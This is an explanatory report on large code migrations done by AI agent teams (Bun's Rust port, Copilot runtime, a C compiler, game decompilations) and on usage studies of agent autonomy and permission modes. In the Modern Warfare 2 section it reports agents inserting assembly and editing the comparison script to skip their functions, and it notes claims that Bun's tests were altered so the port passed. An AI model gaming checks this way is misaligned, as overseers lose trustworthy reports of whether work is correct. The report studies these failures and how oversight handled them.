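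On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner says the agents didn't skip or delete any of the tests, but critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* point out that some had changed in ways that let the Rust version pass. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, a product announcement published after the merge, gives the pass rate as 99.8%. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, reports the same figure from a post Sumner wrote five days before the merge, which covered a single version of Linux.

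The 11 days end at the merge, when the Rust code became the main version for Bun's developers. Sumner was not yet confident enough to release it to everyone. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. During those 14 weeks, the team completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and fixed what it found. It also set up a program to feed unusual input to Bun around the clock. A company planning a similar port should probably budget for months of this kind of checking and treat the 11 days as the time it took to get a version worth testing.

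### What Sumner did

Sumner first chose the language and the order of work, and decided to keep the old structure. After the three hours of discussion and the check of the lifetime table, Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading the agents' output for signs of trouble and telling Claude how to change the loop. This monitoring led to the ban on Git commands and the rule about long comments.

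Sumner couldn't have read all 1,009,272 lines that the port added. At two seconds a line, that would take 560 hours, more than twice the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner instead read a good deal of the Rust code beside the original Zig, and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the rules. Sumner then confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried a number of commands by hand, and merged the port.

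The public commit history can be used to partly check this account. By kiriz's count, 6,667 of the 6,755 commits have the time zone of an automated system and 88 have the time zone of Sumner's Mac. Those 88 include build settings, changes to the program's structure and the final merge. kiriz treats each of them as a human decision, but the time zone only shows which machine made the commit. Sumner told Anderson that Bun's developers hadn't typed code themselves for many months, so Claude may well have written many of the 88 too. The count also misses Sumner's most important interventions, because an edit to a workflow could change thousands of commits without being counted among the 88.

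So Sumner didn't approve each action, but he did supervise the port. Agents worked overnight on problems whose solutions a compiler or a test could check, and during the day he was usually watching. He knew the program thoroughly, having worked on Bun for five years and created it by porting part of another program to Zig by hand. Gergely concludes that such a port needs an engineer who knows the code very well, a very strong test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Someone new to Bun could have started the same 50 workflows, but might not have realised what the long comments meant.

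### What it cost

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Before the merge, the agents wrote 690 million tokens and read 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion that the provider had already processed and stored. Sumner puts the total cost at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents for each line of the original program. The agents read about 113 tokens for every one they wrote. Most of what they read was the history that the harness resends with every call, which costs much less when the provider has stored it.

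Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. According to Gergely, $165,000 is roughly one software engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company, so the three engineers would have cost around three times as much in salaries alone. A year without other improvements to Bun would have been a bigger problem than the expense, and Sumner says the team would never have accepted it.

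Sumner is unusually well placed to make that estimate but also has a stake in it, and no team of engineers will ever do the port by hand to test it. The $165,000 also leaves out Sumner's time, the machines that ran the tests and the team's work between the merge and the release. Willison points out that people who work at Anthropic don't pay for their tokens. Another company would have to pay full price for a first attempt that might fail.

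Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours, over 200 times METR's 27-hour time horizon for the best public models. The two figures are easier to reconcile when the job is divided into smaller tasks. Translating 1,448 files under common rules is much like solving a thousand one-hour maths problems, which METR counts as only a one-hour task. Settling the rules, untangling the crates and noticing when the whole process had gone wrong were harder to divide, and Sumner was closely involved in all three. The port is therefore good evidence of what many agents can do within a well-designed process, but much weaker evidence that one agent could have done the job alone.

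### A port without a ready test suite

Few programs have tests as thorough and portable as Bun's. Mike Krieger, who helps lead Anthropic's experimental products group, had no ready test suite for an internal tool written in Python. In *How Anthropic Builds*, Krieger (2026) describes setting up a dynamic workflow to port the tool to TypeScript over a weekend and returning on Monday to a working version. Anthropic gives its size as 165,000 lines.

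Krieger had a more mundane reason than Sumner for the port. The team delivered the tool as a single file, which took about eight minutes to produce for each platform, or half an hour for every release. After the port, that step took about two seconds, and the tool started six times faster.

Krieger wanted to redesign the program, so the agents could not just match each new file to an old one. Their rulebook was a design document, which reviewing agents checked for flaws. Krieger then ran the entire migration, used the results to improve the rules and the workflow, and ran it again, keeping only the code from the third run. Agents can make it sensible to test a plan by writing a program of this size and throwing it away twice, which few managers would ask programmers to do. Anthropic says the main part of the port used 27 million tokens. Bun's agents used 6.6 billion, not counting stored input,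 but it isn't clear how much of Krieger's testing the 27 million includes.

The choice of language also changed the loop. TypeScript's compiler can check a piece of code in seconds, so Krieger's agents ran it as they worked, while Sumner's had to wait for a separate stage. Krieger used twelve subagents for the main translation, running Claude Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model than Sumner's. Anthropic suggests saving the largest models for reviewing and for writing rules that other agents will follow. A Python function can accept any object with the right features, but the TypeScript version had to declare those features. Sumner had worked out Bun's memory lifetimes in advance, whereas Krieger had the agents translate first and then look for what was missing.

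To check the result, Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through the old and new versions and compared the output. The Python program served as a test oracle, a way to tell automatically whether an output is right. A separate agent worked on fixing each scenario whose output differed, and the loop continued until all seven matched. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing whatever failed. Anthropic says this caught small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have included.

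Four nights are longer than a weekend, so the weekend must cover the port up to the first working version, not all the testing that followed. Seven scenarios are very few for a program of 165,000 lines. An old program can supply the right answer for any input, but only if someone thinks to try that input, and the model that did the port designed most of the tests. That may be good enough for an internal tool whose users can easily report a fault to the person who ported it, but it would be much riskier for software with millions of downloads.

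### Anthropic's six steps

Anthropic's migration guide combines the two approaches into a general method. The company says that in one month its individual developers migrated ten packages, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

Before the first step, the guide requires a "judge", which is a set of checks that can run on both the old program and the new one. Many test suites are unsuitable because they call internal functions that won't exist after the migration. Agents can rewrite some of these tests to check the program's external behavior, while other agents make sure the new versions are no easier to pass. The judge also needs testing, to confirm that it passes the original program and fails a deliberately broken copy.

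The steps are then:

1. Write the translation rules, map which files depend on which, and list what the new language needs to know that the old code never stated.
2. Test the rules on a small sample, or on a complete trial run if the program is getting a new design, and discard the output.
3. Translate everything, with reviewers checking each piece.
4. Fix the compiler errors.
5. Run the program and fix the crashes.
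6. Compare its behaviour with the original's and fix the differences.

The guide tries to rely as little as possible on an agent's memory. In the third step, a script finds the files that still need translating by checking which ones have a translation on disk, so an interrupted migration can pick up where it stopped. An agent that isn't sure how to translate a passage marks it for the next step. If the two reviewers disagree, a third agent decides. Later, when many agents are fixing failed tests, only one process may rebuild the program. It collects their fixes, rebuilds once and reruns the affected tests. Rebuilding is the slowest job on the machine, and this keeps dozens of agents from starting it at the same time.

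Most of the human work comes in the first two steps, where a mistake in the rules can spread to every file. Anthropic tells people to look for patterns in the later steps and leave individual failures to the agents. It also warns readers not to follow the guide blindly, since every migration is different.

The method makes sense, and both ports support its main parts. But Anthropic's evidence consists of successes by its own staff using its own models, and the company sells the tokens that such projects consume. The guide's claim that the worst case is now having to delete the new code and try again holds only when a port obviously fails. A port that passes every check despite a bug can do more harm, because the team switches to it, stops maintaining the old version and finds out months later that the tax line is missing from its invoices.

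## Which other tasks can be handed over whole?

By late 2026, besides porting Bun, agents had upgraded code across whole companies, built a compiler from scratch and written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of these jobs had four things in common with the Bun port: agents could do the parts separately, the right result was already specified, a program could check the work, and a failed attempt could be thrown away with little loss. Each of these removes a decision that a person would otherwise have to make while the agents work. If one is missing, a person has to make that decision or it won't get made.

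### One change in many repositories

The easiest job to hand over is often a small change that a company needs to make in hundreds of places. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software, wanted its own repositories to use a newer kind of build machine. Doing this by hand would have meant opening more than a hundred pull requests and then chasing each team to merge its own. Alvis (2026), in *We stopped doing migrations by hand. A bot does them now*, describes writing a prompt, starting an automated process and going back to other work, with 150 pull requests open by the next day.

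The process first runs a text search for the outdated setting, so the company pays for an AI model only where the search finds it. The model then gets a narrow prompt listing the exact names to replace, their replacements and the awkward cases to watch for. Every pull request starts as a draft. Alvis reviewed the drafts in bulk before passing them to the teams, and considers this step essential. At a minute each, 150 drafts would take two and a half hours to review. Alvis also says an ordinary script could have made the change, with more work to cover the odd cases. The 150 pull requests therefore repeat one easy task, and are weak evidence of how well agents do hard ones.

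Spotify has a background agent called Honk that makes changes across its thousands of repositories. In *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026) say that automated pull requests can become a bottleneck because agents produce them faster than people can accept them. They also favour aggressive standardisation, which makes sense because one set of instructions will work in more repositories if the repositories are alike.

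Salesforce, which makes business software, used AI agents to move 33 API endpoints, the addresses at which other programs can request data or actions, to a new system. The company says the work took 13 days, compared with its estimate of 231 person-days by hand, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*. The agents built, tested and repaired the code without anyone stepping in. Engineers reviewed the work in five pull requests, one of which contained 21 endpoints, and their comments went into the rules that the agents followed from then on.

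Salesforce's claim that this was 18 times faster is less reliable. Its estimate comes to exactly seven person-days per endpoint, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a plan. The claim also compares person-days with calendar days. If three engineers worked all 13 days, they used 39 person-days, about a sixth of the estimated effort.

### Large programs on a new platform

Google has been moving machine-learning models from TensorFlow, a framework for building them, to a newer one, JAX. The two frameworks handle a model's internal state so differently that a line-by-line translation won't work, yet the new model must compute the same results as the old one. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes how Google divides the job among several agents. A planner maps how the model's parts depend on one another and puts the parts that don't depend on untranslated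 code first. An orchestrator hands out the steps in manageable groups, with written guidance and examples from earlier manual migrations. A coder writes each part and keeps testing and fixing it until it works.

Google's system checks a layer, which is one stage of the model's calculation, by searching for an input that makes the old and new layers disagree. It measures how far they disagree on one input, then keeps adjusting that input to increase the disagreement. If the layers give almost the same answer even on the worst input it can find, the translation is probably right. Google reports a speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times on complex YouTube models. Jobs that used to take an engineer several months now take a few weeks of code generation, followed by expert review.

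GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its own coding agent, is closer to Bun in size. Agents wrote most of the 800,000 or more lines of Rust that replaced the TypeScript version. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens. That is about 15 cents per line, compared with 16 cents for Bun. Toub, who led the port, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents.

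Sumner had switched Bun over all at once, but Toub replaced the Copilot runtime piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests. An interface between the two languages let finished Rust parts run beside the remaining TypeScript, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions. By late August, GitHub (2026) had announced that the command-line version of Copilot ran on the Rust runtime, with its terminal interface still in TypeScript. The two projects took about equally long to deliver something users could rely on, although the gradual approach looks much slower if the 14 weeks between Bun's merge and its release are left out.

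GitHub promoted the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates built the parts that let other programming languages use the runtime, and they reviewed the code, though nobody read all 800,000 lines.

Smaller teams have tried similar ports. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou describes moving the company Mergify's command-line tool from Python to Rust, one command at a time, over more than forty pull requests and a month of review. In *Grit*, Chacon reports that agents rewrote all of Git in Rust and that the new version passes Git's entire test suite.

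### New programs and formal proofs

Chacon got the idea from an experiment that Anthropic published in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Each agent ran in an endless loop, starting a new task as soon as it finished the last. A few had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. Carlini wrote tests, watched for recurring mistakes, and changed the agents' environment to prevent them, but he did not approve the agents' actions or assign their tasks.

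The finished compiler could build the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still needed GCC, an established C compiler, to produce one piece of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off. These were the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have long since overtaken it. The previous model, Opus 4.5, couldn't produce a compiler that worked on any large real project.

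Carlini's experiment produced a new program, but the work was closer to a migration than to inventing a product, because people settled decades ago what C code should do. Anyone who is unsure can compile the code with GCC and see what it does.

Formal proofs have an even stricter check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, the company reported in November in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

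A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so no mathematician has to read the steps. Agents can also divide the work, because once they have an exact statement of an intermediate result, one can prove it while another uses it. A person still needs to check that the final statement, as written for the computer, means the same as Fermat's theorem.

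### Four decisions that people don't have to make

On any large project, someone has to decide who does what next. If the parts are independent, a simple list is enough. Carlini's agents claimed tasks by saving small files in a shared folder, and if two of them claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work.

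Carlini got round this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and switching more files back to GCC narrowed it down. Each agent could now work on a different bug. Finding pairs of files that failed only in combination took a further search. A task that seems to have no independent parts can sometimes be split up, but here a person had to work out how.

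An existing specification settles what the program should do. Danjou argues that the old advice never to rewrite working software doesn't apply to ports, because a port only re-expresses decisions people have already made. Old programs contain many odd exceptions that somebody added after a customer complained, and a faithful port keeps them even if nobody remembers why they are there. In a new product, the agent must ask about each such case or guess.

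With a test oracle, nobody has to judge whether each piece of work is right or when the job is finished. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' environment, and warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to block such changes. Left alone, an agent could spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so a quick option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept its own sample from run to run, so it could notice when something in that sample stopped working, and together the agents covered all the files.

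Approving actions in advance matters less when they are easy to undo. Carlini ran the agents in bypass mode, which would be reckless on a computer with anything valuable on it. But each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off environment that the harness could replace with a fresh one. When one agent accidentally shut down the program running it, this only stopped its own loop. CircleCI's drafts provide similar protection, since a bad pull request changes nothing until a team merges it. After the merge, a change becomes harder to undo because other code starts to depend on it and customers may already have received the wrong invoices.

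Someone still has to choose the task and set all this up. Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed Carlini's compiler and was generally impressed. He concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding (summarised in Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

### A game that ran on the wrong code

A project to reconstruct the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* comes close to isolating the effect of one condition, a reliable test oracle. The developer Maurice Heumann wanted to recover the game's source code from the finished program, a process called decompilation. The original game was an exact specification, the work divided into thousands of functions, and bad code was easy to delete, but at first there was no reliable way to check whether the new code was correct. Three agents rewrote functions and a fourth reviewed them,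 according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, which draws on Heumann's blog.

In the first month, the agents completed about 80% of the functions, and the game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*. The code was very readable but full of mistakes. The agents had invented some of the logic, left out other parts, and made one routine lookup vastly slower than it needed to be.

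The reviewing agent approved this because it had no objective standard for accepting work. The other agents' comments justifying their changes also tended to persuade it. Sumner had only told reviewers to distrust long comments, but Heumann's team eventually deleted every comment. The agents also drifted from their instructions, so a timer made them reread the instructions every hour. The team tried to repair the first four weeks of code, which took longer than starting again would have.

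The team then switched to the compiler that had built the original game. That compiler should be able to turn a correctly reconstructed function into the same bytes as the original, so a script compared the bytes of each function. The script handled references to other parts of the program separately because their addresses had changed. A match guaranteed that the function behaved exactly as it had in 2009, including any bugs.

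The agents immediately tried to cheat. Some put assembly language, a readable form of machine code, directly into their functions, which could produce the right bytes without recovering the source code Heumann wanted. Agents also repeatedly tried to edit the script so it would skip their function. Heumann banned the assembly language and had a separate system check the script for changes. After almost two more months, the code included 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched exactly. Heumann believes the remaining 16% also behave correctly.

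Cheaper models had produced extremely bad results before the check was in place, but with it they could also do the work. Late in the project, 14 of the 16 main agents ran one of them, OpenAI's Luna. Heumann estimates that the whole project cost about €1,200 in subscriptions and would have cost between $200,000 and $250,000 at per-token prices.

This was one project, and the team changed other things besides the check, such as removing the comments. But the first month is good evidence that neither a working menu nor an approving reviewer can replace an oracle. The project met the other three conditions from the start, and the agents still produced a month of code that the team should have thrown away.

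A more recent decompilation went much faster. Aditya Singh's agents reproduced a 2004 prototype of the game *Resident Evil 4* byte for byte in less than seven days, according to *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*, a report on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. The result has more than 523,000 lines. Singh didn't have to set step-by-step goals, but he did occasionally restart the software when it used too much memory. A surviving file with the original function names helped a lot. Singh and the agents still had to add 782 special markers to make the compiler produce exactly the right bytes, and these markers don't make the code any easier for a person to understand.

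### Finishing without an oracle

Agents can finish a large job without an oracle. A preprint from August 2026 describes how agents restructured 189 files with no test oracle and no human code review. Restructuring changes how code is organised and should leave its behaviour alone, so the old version still determines what the new one must do. Without an oracle, though, anyone who wants to use the result needs some other reason to believe that the behaviour stayed the same, and Heumann's first month is a warning against relying on how the code looks.

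An older study checked both whether an agent had changed all the necessary code and whether the program still worked. In *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration*, Almeida, Xavier and Valente (2025) had GitHub's agent upgrade ten programs to a new version of SQLAlchemy, a library that connects Python programs to databases. The agent correctly migrated a median of 100% of the places that used the library, but the median pass rate on the programs' tests was only 39.75%.

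Agents have improved so much since 2025 that the pass rate is out of date, but the gap is still a good reason to be careful with reports that a project is "100% migrated". In the web shop, an agent could replace every call to the old invoice library with the correct new call and still leave the program unable to print an invoice, perhaps because the new version returns prices in a format the rest of the code can't handle.

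### Jobs that still need a person

Much ordinary programming lacks at least one of the four conditions. In May 2025, Microsoft began trying GitHub's cloud-based Copilot agent on the .NET runtime, millions of lines of code that many other programs depend on. The project merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. Microsoft puts the agent's success rate at 67.9%, apparently leaving out pull requests that were still undecided, and its own staff's at 87.1%. The early part of the trial used models that are now far out of date, but even with newer models, someone still has to decide whether a change belongs in the program. That question hardly arises when every repository needs the same update.

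Good code is also hard to specify, because badly written code can still pass every test. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who supports programming with agents and recently joined Anthropic, describes the agents' code as bloated, with a lot of copying and awkward, brittle abstractions. One of Carlini's agents had the job of improving the compiler's design, but the quality of the code was still well below what an expert Rust programmer would write.

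Research often has no specification or oracle, because nobody knows the answer yet. That may help explain why OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the few-hour research tasks that people gave them. Mathematics is partly an exception, since a proof checker can check a new proof as easily as an old one, though it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

Programmers can easily forget to ask whether a mistake would be easy to undo, because with code it usually is. After Heumann's agents wiped some of the virtual machines they were working in, Heumann started building a safer environment for them. A company whose agent wiped its customer database might not get the data back. Sending an email to 10,000 customers also divides easily, has clear instructions and allows automatic checks, but nobody can unsend the emails. A sensible way to delegate it is to have the agent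 write the message, prepare the list and send a trial copy to the staff, and leave the real mailing to a person.

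## How much freedom do users give agents in practice?

Most users give an agent very little freedom at a time. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts less than a minute, then the agent stops and the user decides what happens next. But about one turn in a thousand lasts most of an hour or longer, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, where the agent almost never asks for permission. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and keep the usage records. Outside researchers have checked some of the figures on smaller groups of users.

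### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sets of records. The first came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. This let it measure how long the agent worked, whether the user approved each action and when the user interrupted. The second came from agents that customers build themselves and connect to Anthropic's models through its public developer API. Those requests arrive one by one, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which belong to the same session, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and examined each one along with the instructions and conversation that came before it.

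Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of this material, so a Claude model read it instead. The model judged how complex each task was and whether a person seemed to be involved, and it rated each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic compared the results with its own employees' data where it could, but a consistent mistake by Claude would still affect every figure based on its judgement. Anthropic timed the turns, so their lengths don't depend on Claude's judgement.

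### Short turns and a few very long ones

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and it barely changed over the months of the study. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

It then fell somewhat, and Anthropic isn't sure why. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that a larger and more varied group could have changed the distribution. People may also have returned from the holidays and switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

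The rise in turn lengths was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks. It also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, but that is a much bigger claim than turn lengths alone can support.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzes Claude Code records from companies in spring 2026. The longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after Claude Opus 4.7 arrived, so a new model can evidently prompt people to try longer runs. But they soon settled near 90 minutes, about the same as with the previous model.

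The closest thing to an independent check on Anthropic's results is *SWE-chat*, a Stanford University study (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had installed a tool that records and publishes their work with coding agents. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the researchers used only that part when they compared their results with Anthropic's.

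| Source | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | 2026, to September | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The table covers three different groups of people, so it can't show whether turns got longer during 2026. The Jellyfish median is also less informative than it looks, because Jellyfish adds a minute to the length of every turn, which makes one minute the lowest possible result.

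A long turn doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did much. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent more than three hours waiting for an automatic build and test process to finish, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Turn length can also understate how much control the user has given up, because a faster model, or an agent that divides the work among subagents, finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

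Jellyfish also reports that people were barely involved in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Some of that difference comes from measuring involvement as the share of the turn's time during which a person was active. Someone who types for half a minute is active for half of a one-minute turn but only about 0.5% of a 94-minute one.

### Approving less and interrupting more

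Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that people keep supervising the agent as they learn to trust it, but switch from approving its actions to monitoring them. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely have to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

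That may well be what happened, but other causes would produce similar figures, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only mean that users had found the setting for it. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more input from them however they supervise. And if they let turns run longer, they have more time to interrupt each one, so interruptions per turn could rise even if users were watching no more closely.

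The curve may also partly reflect differences between enthusiasts and everybody else. The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent, or got little out of it, had probably left or cut back long before reaching that number.

Users' reasons for interrupting also weaken the case that interruptions show careful oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they step in with a correction or missing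 information in only about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back more often once the agent had finished, correcting its work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed after about 46% of prompts. These programmers seem to supervise mainly by letting the agent finish and then objecting to what it has done. That works well enough for code on the programmer's own machine, but it doesn't help with an action that took effect during the turn.

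Over time, the same programmers let agents write more of their code. In September 2026, the researchers looked back over eight months of sessions. The agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept in under 20% of sessions in February, and in over half of sessions in the most recent months. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others. They also kept more of what the agent wrote, 65% compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agent's work was better in these sessions or the users were less careful.

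### When the agent stops to ask

An agent's freedom also depends on how often it hands decisions back to the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The company had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping.

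| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and treats these stops as a form of oversight. It concedes that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Questions can also come from product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for an answer before it changes anything.

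The Stanford data contradicts part of this. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, and were surprised by how much this differed from Anthropic's result. The two studies may have counted different things. The second most common reason Claude Code stopped in Anthropic's study was to collect test results, which isn't asking for clarification in the ordinary sense. The Stanford programmers had also published their sessions, so they were probably keener and more practised than most. Still, given the Stanford figures, it would be unwise to assume that an agent left alone will ask when it is unsure.

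### Agents that other companies build

Nearly all Claude Code users use it for programming. Anthropic's sample of tool calls from the public API covers thousands of customers and a wider range of work. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

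The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, it was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when nobody was. For example, it could mistake a message from a customer that an agent was only sorting for a message from someone directing the agent. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had no person involved at the time, though someone may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

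People were also less involved in harder tasks. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds of them, and that the people who set complex tasks may be more experienced users.

Only 0.8% of the actions in this sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Irreversible actions also look rarer than they would if Anthropic had counted agents instead of individual actions. An agent that edits 500 files adds 500 reversible actions to the sample, while a customer service agent that looks up an order, drafts a reply and sends it adds three actions, one of them irreversible. Because so many of the actions came from software engineering, the low average mostly reflects programming.

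The risk scores need even more caution. Claude gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading a lower risk score (2.2 out of 10) than installing bug fixes on live websites (3.6). Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the most alarming actions in the sample, such as planting code to steal passwords, were safety tests. It intends the scores for comparing kinds of action, not as measurements. The study also covers only one company's models, over a few months ending in early 2026.

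### Permission settings by mid-2026

When Anthropic announced its new default in August 2026, it published more direct evidence of how much approval users wanted. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and by June 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets the agent run any matching command without asking. That share of users was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

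Most of these rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A rule that allows Python lets an agent write and run a script that deletes a folder or uploads a file. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote an allow-rule had in effect approved nearly everything in advance, perhaps without realising it.

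Altogether, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a command at least once, which doesn't show much about how people normally worked. The 25% figure for bypass mode covers users of all levels and counts only how a session started, so it doesn't show that users had become more cautious since February, when full automatic approval accounted for over 40% of the most experienced users' sessions. Anthropic was also using these numbers to argue that many people had already given up on approving each action, and that an automatic approver would be safer than what they were doing instead.

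The automatic approver became the default on 14 August for subscribers who hadn't already chosen something else. Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules in this mode, because they would let commands skip the check. If the approver blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Enterprise customers had to switch the approver on themselves at first. In late October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

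The new default makes later usage figures harder to interpret. Until August, users who approved nothing had chosen not to, but now some of them may never have opened the settings.

### Bigger requests and more agents at once

OpenAI's records show a similar split between most users and a small, intensive group. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied use of Codex up to June 2026. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors. They used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who made at least one request in a month estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

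That is a large change in five months, but a user needs only one such request in a month to count. The sample was also small, one in a thousand individual accounts, and included only people who let OpenAI train on their data. In the first turn of a conversation, users were more than twice as likely as in the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over a big job and then spend several turns getting it right.

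Over a week in June, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two turns running at the same time, compared with 10.7% of users at OpenAI. Nearly 29% of OpenAI users had five or more agents running at once at some point. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day. For the top 1%, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

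Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as a preview of how agents will be used when few obstacles remain. OpenAI is an unusually favourable setting, since its staff have no limits on use and work with the people who build the models. A bank or a hospital might remove every obstacle to adoption and still want a person to review each change. Running time also doesn't measure how much of the agents' work anyone checked.

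### What developers say about trust

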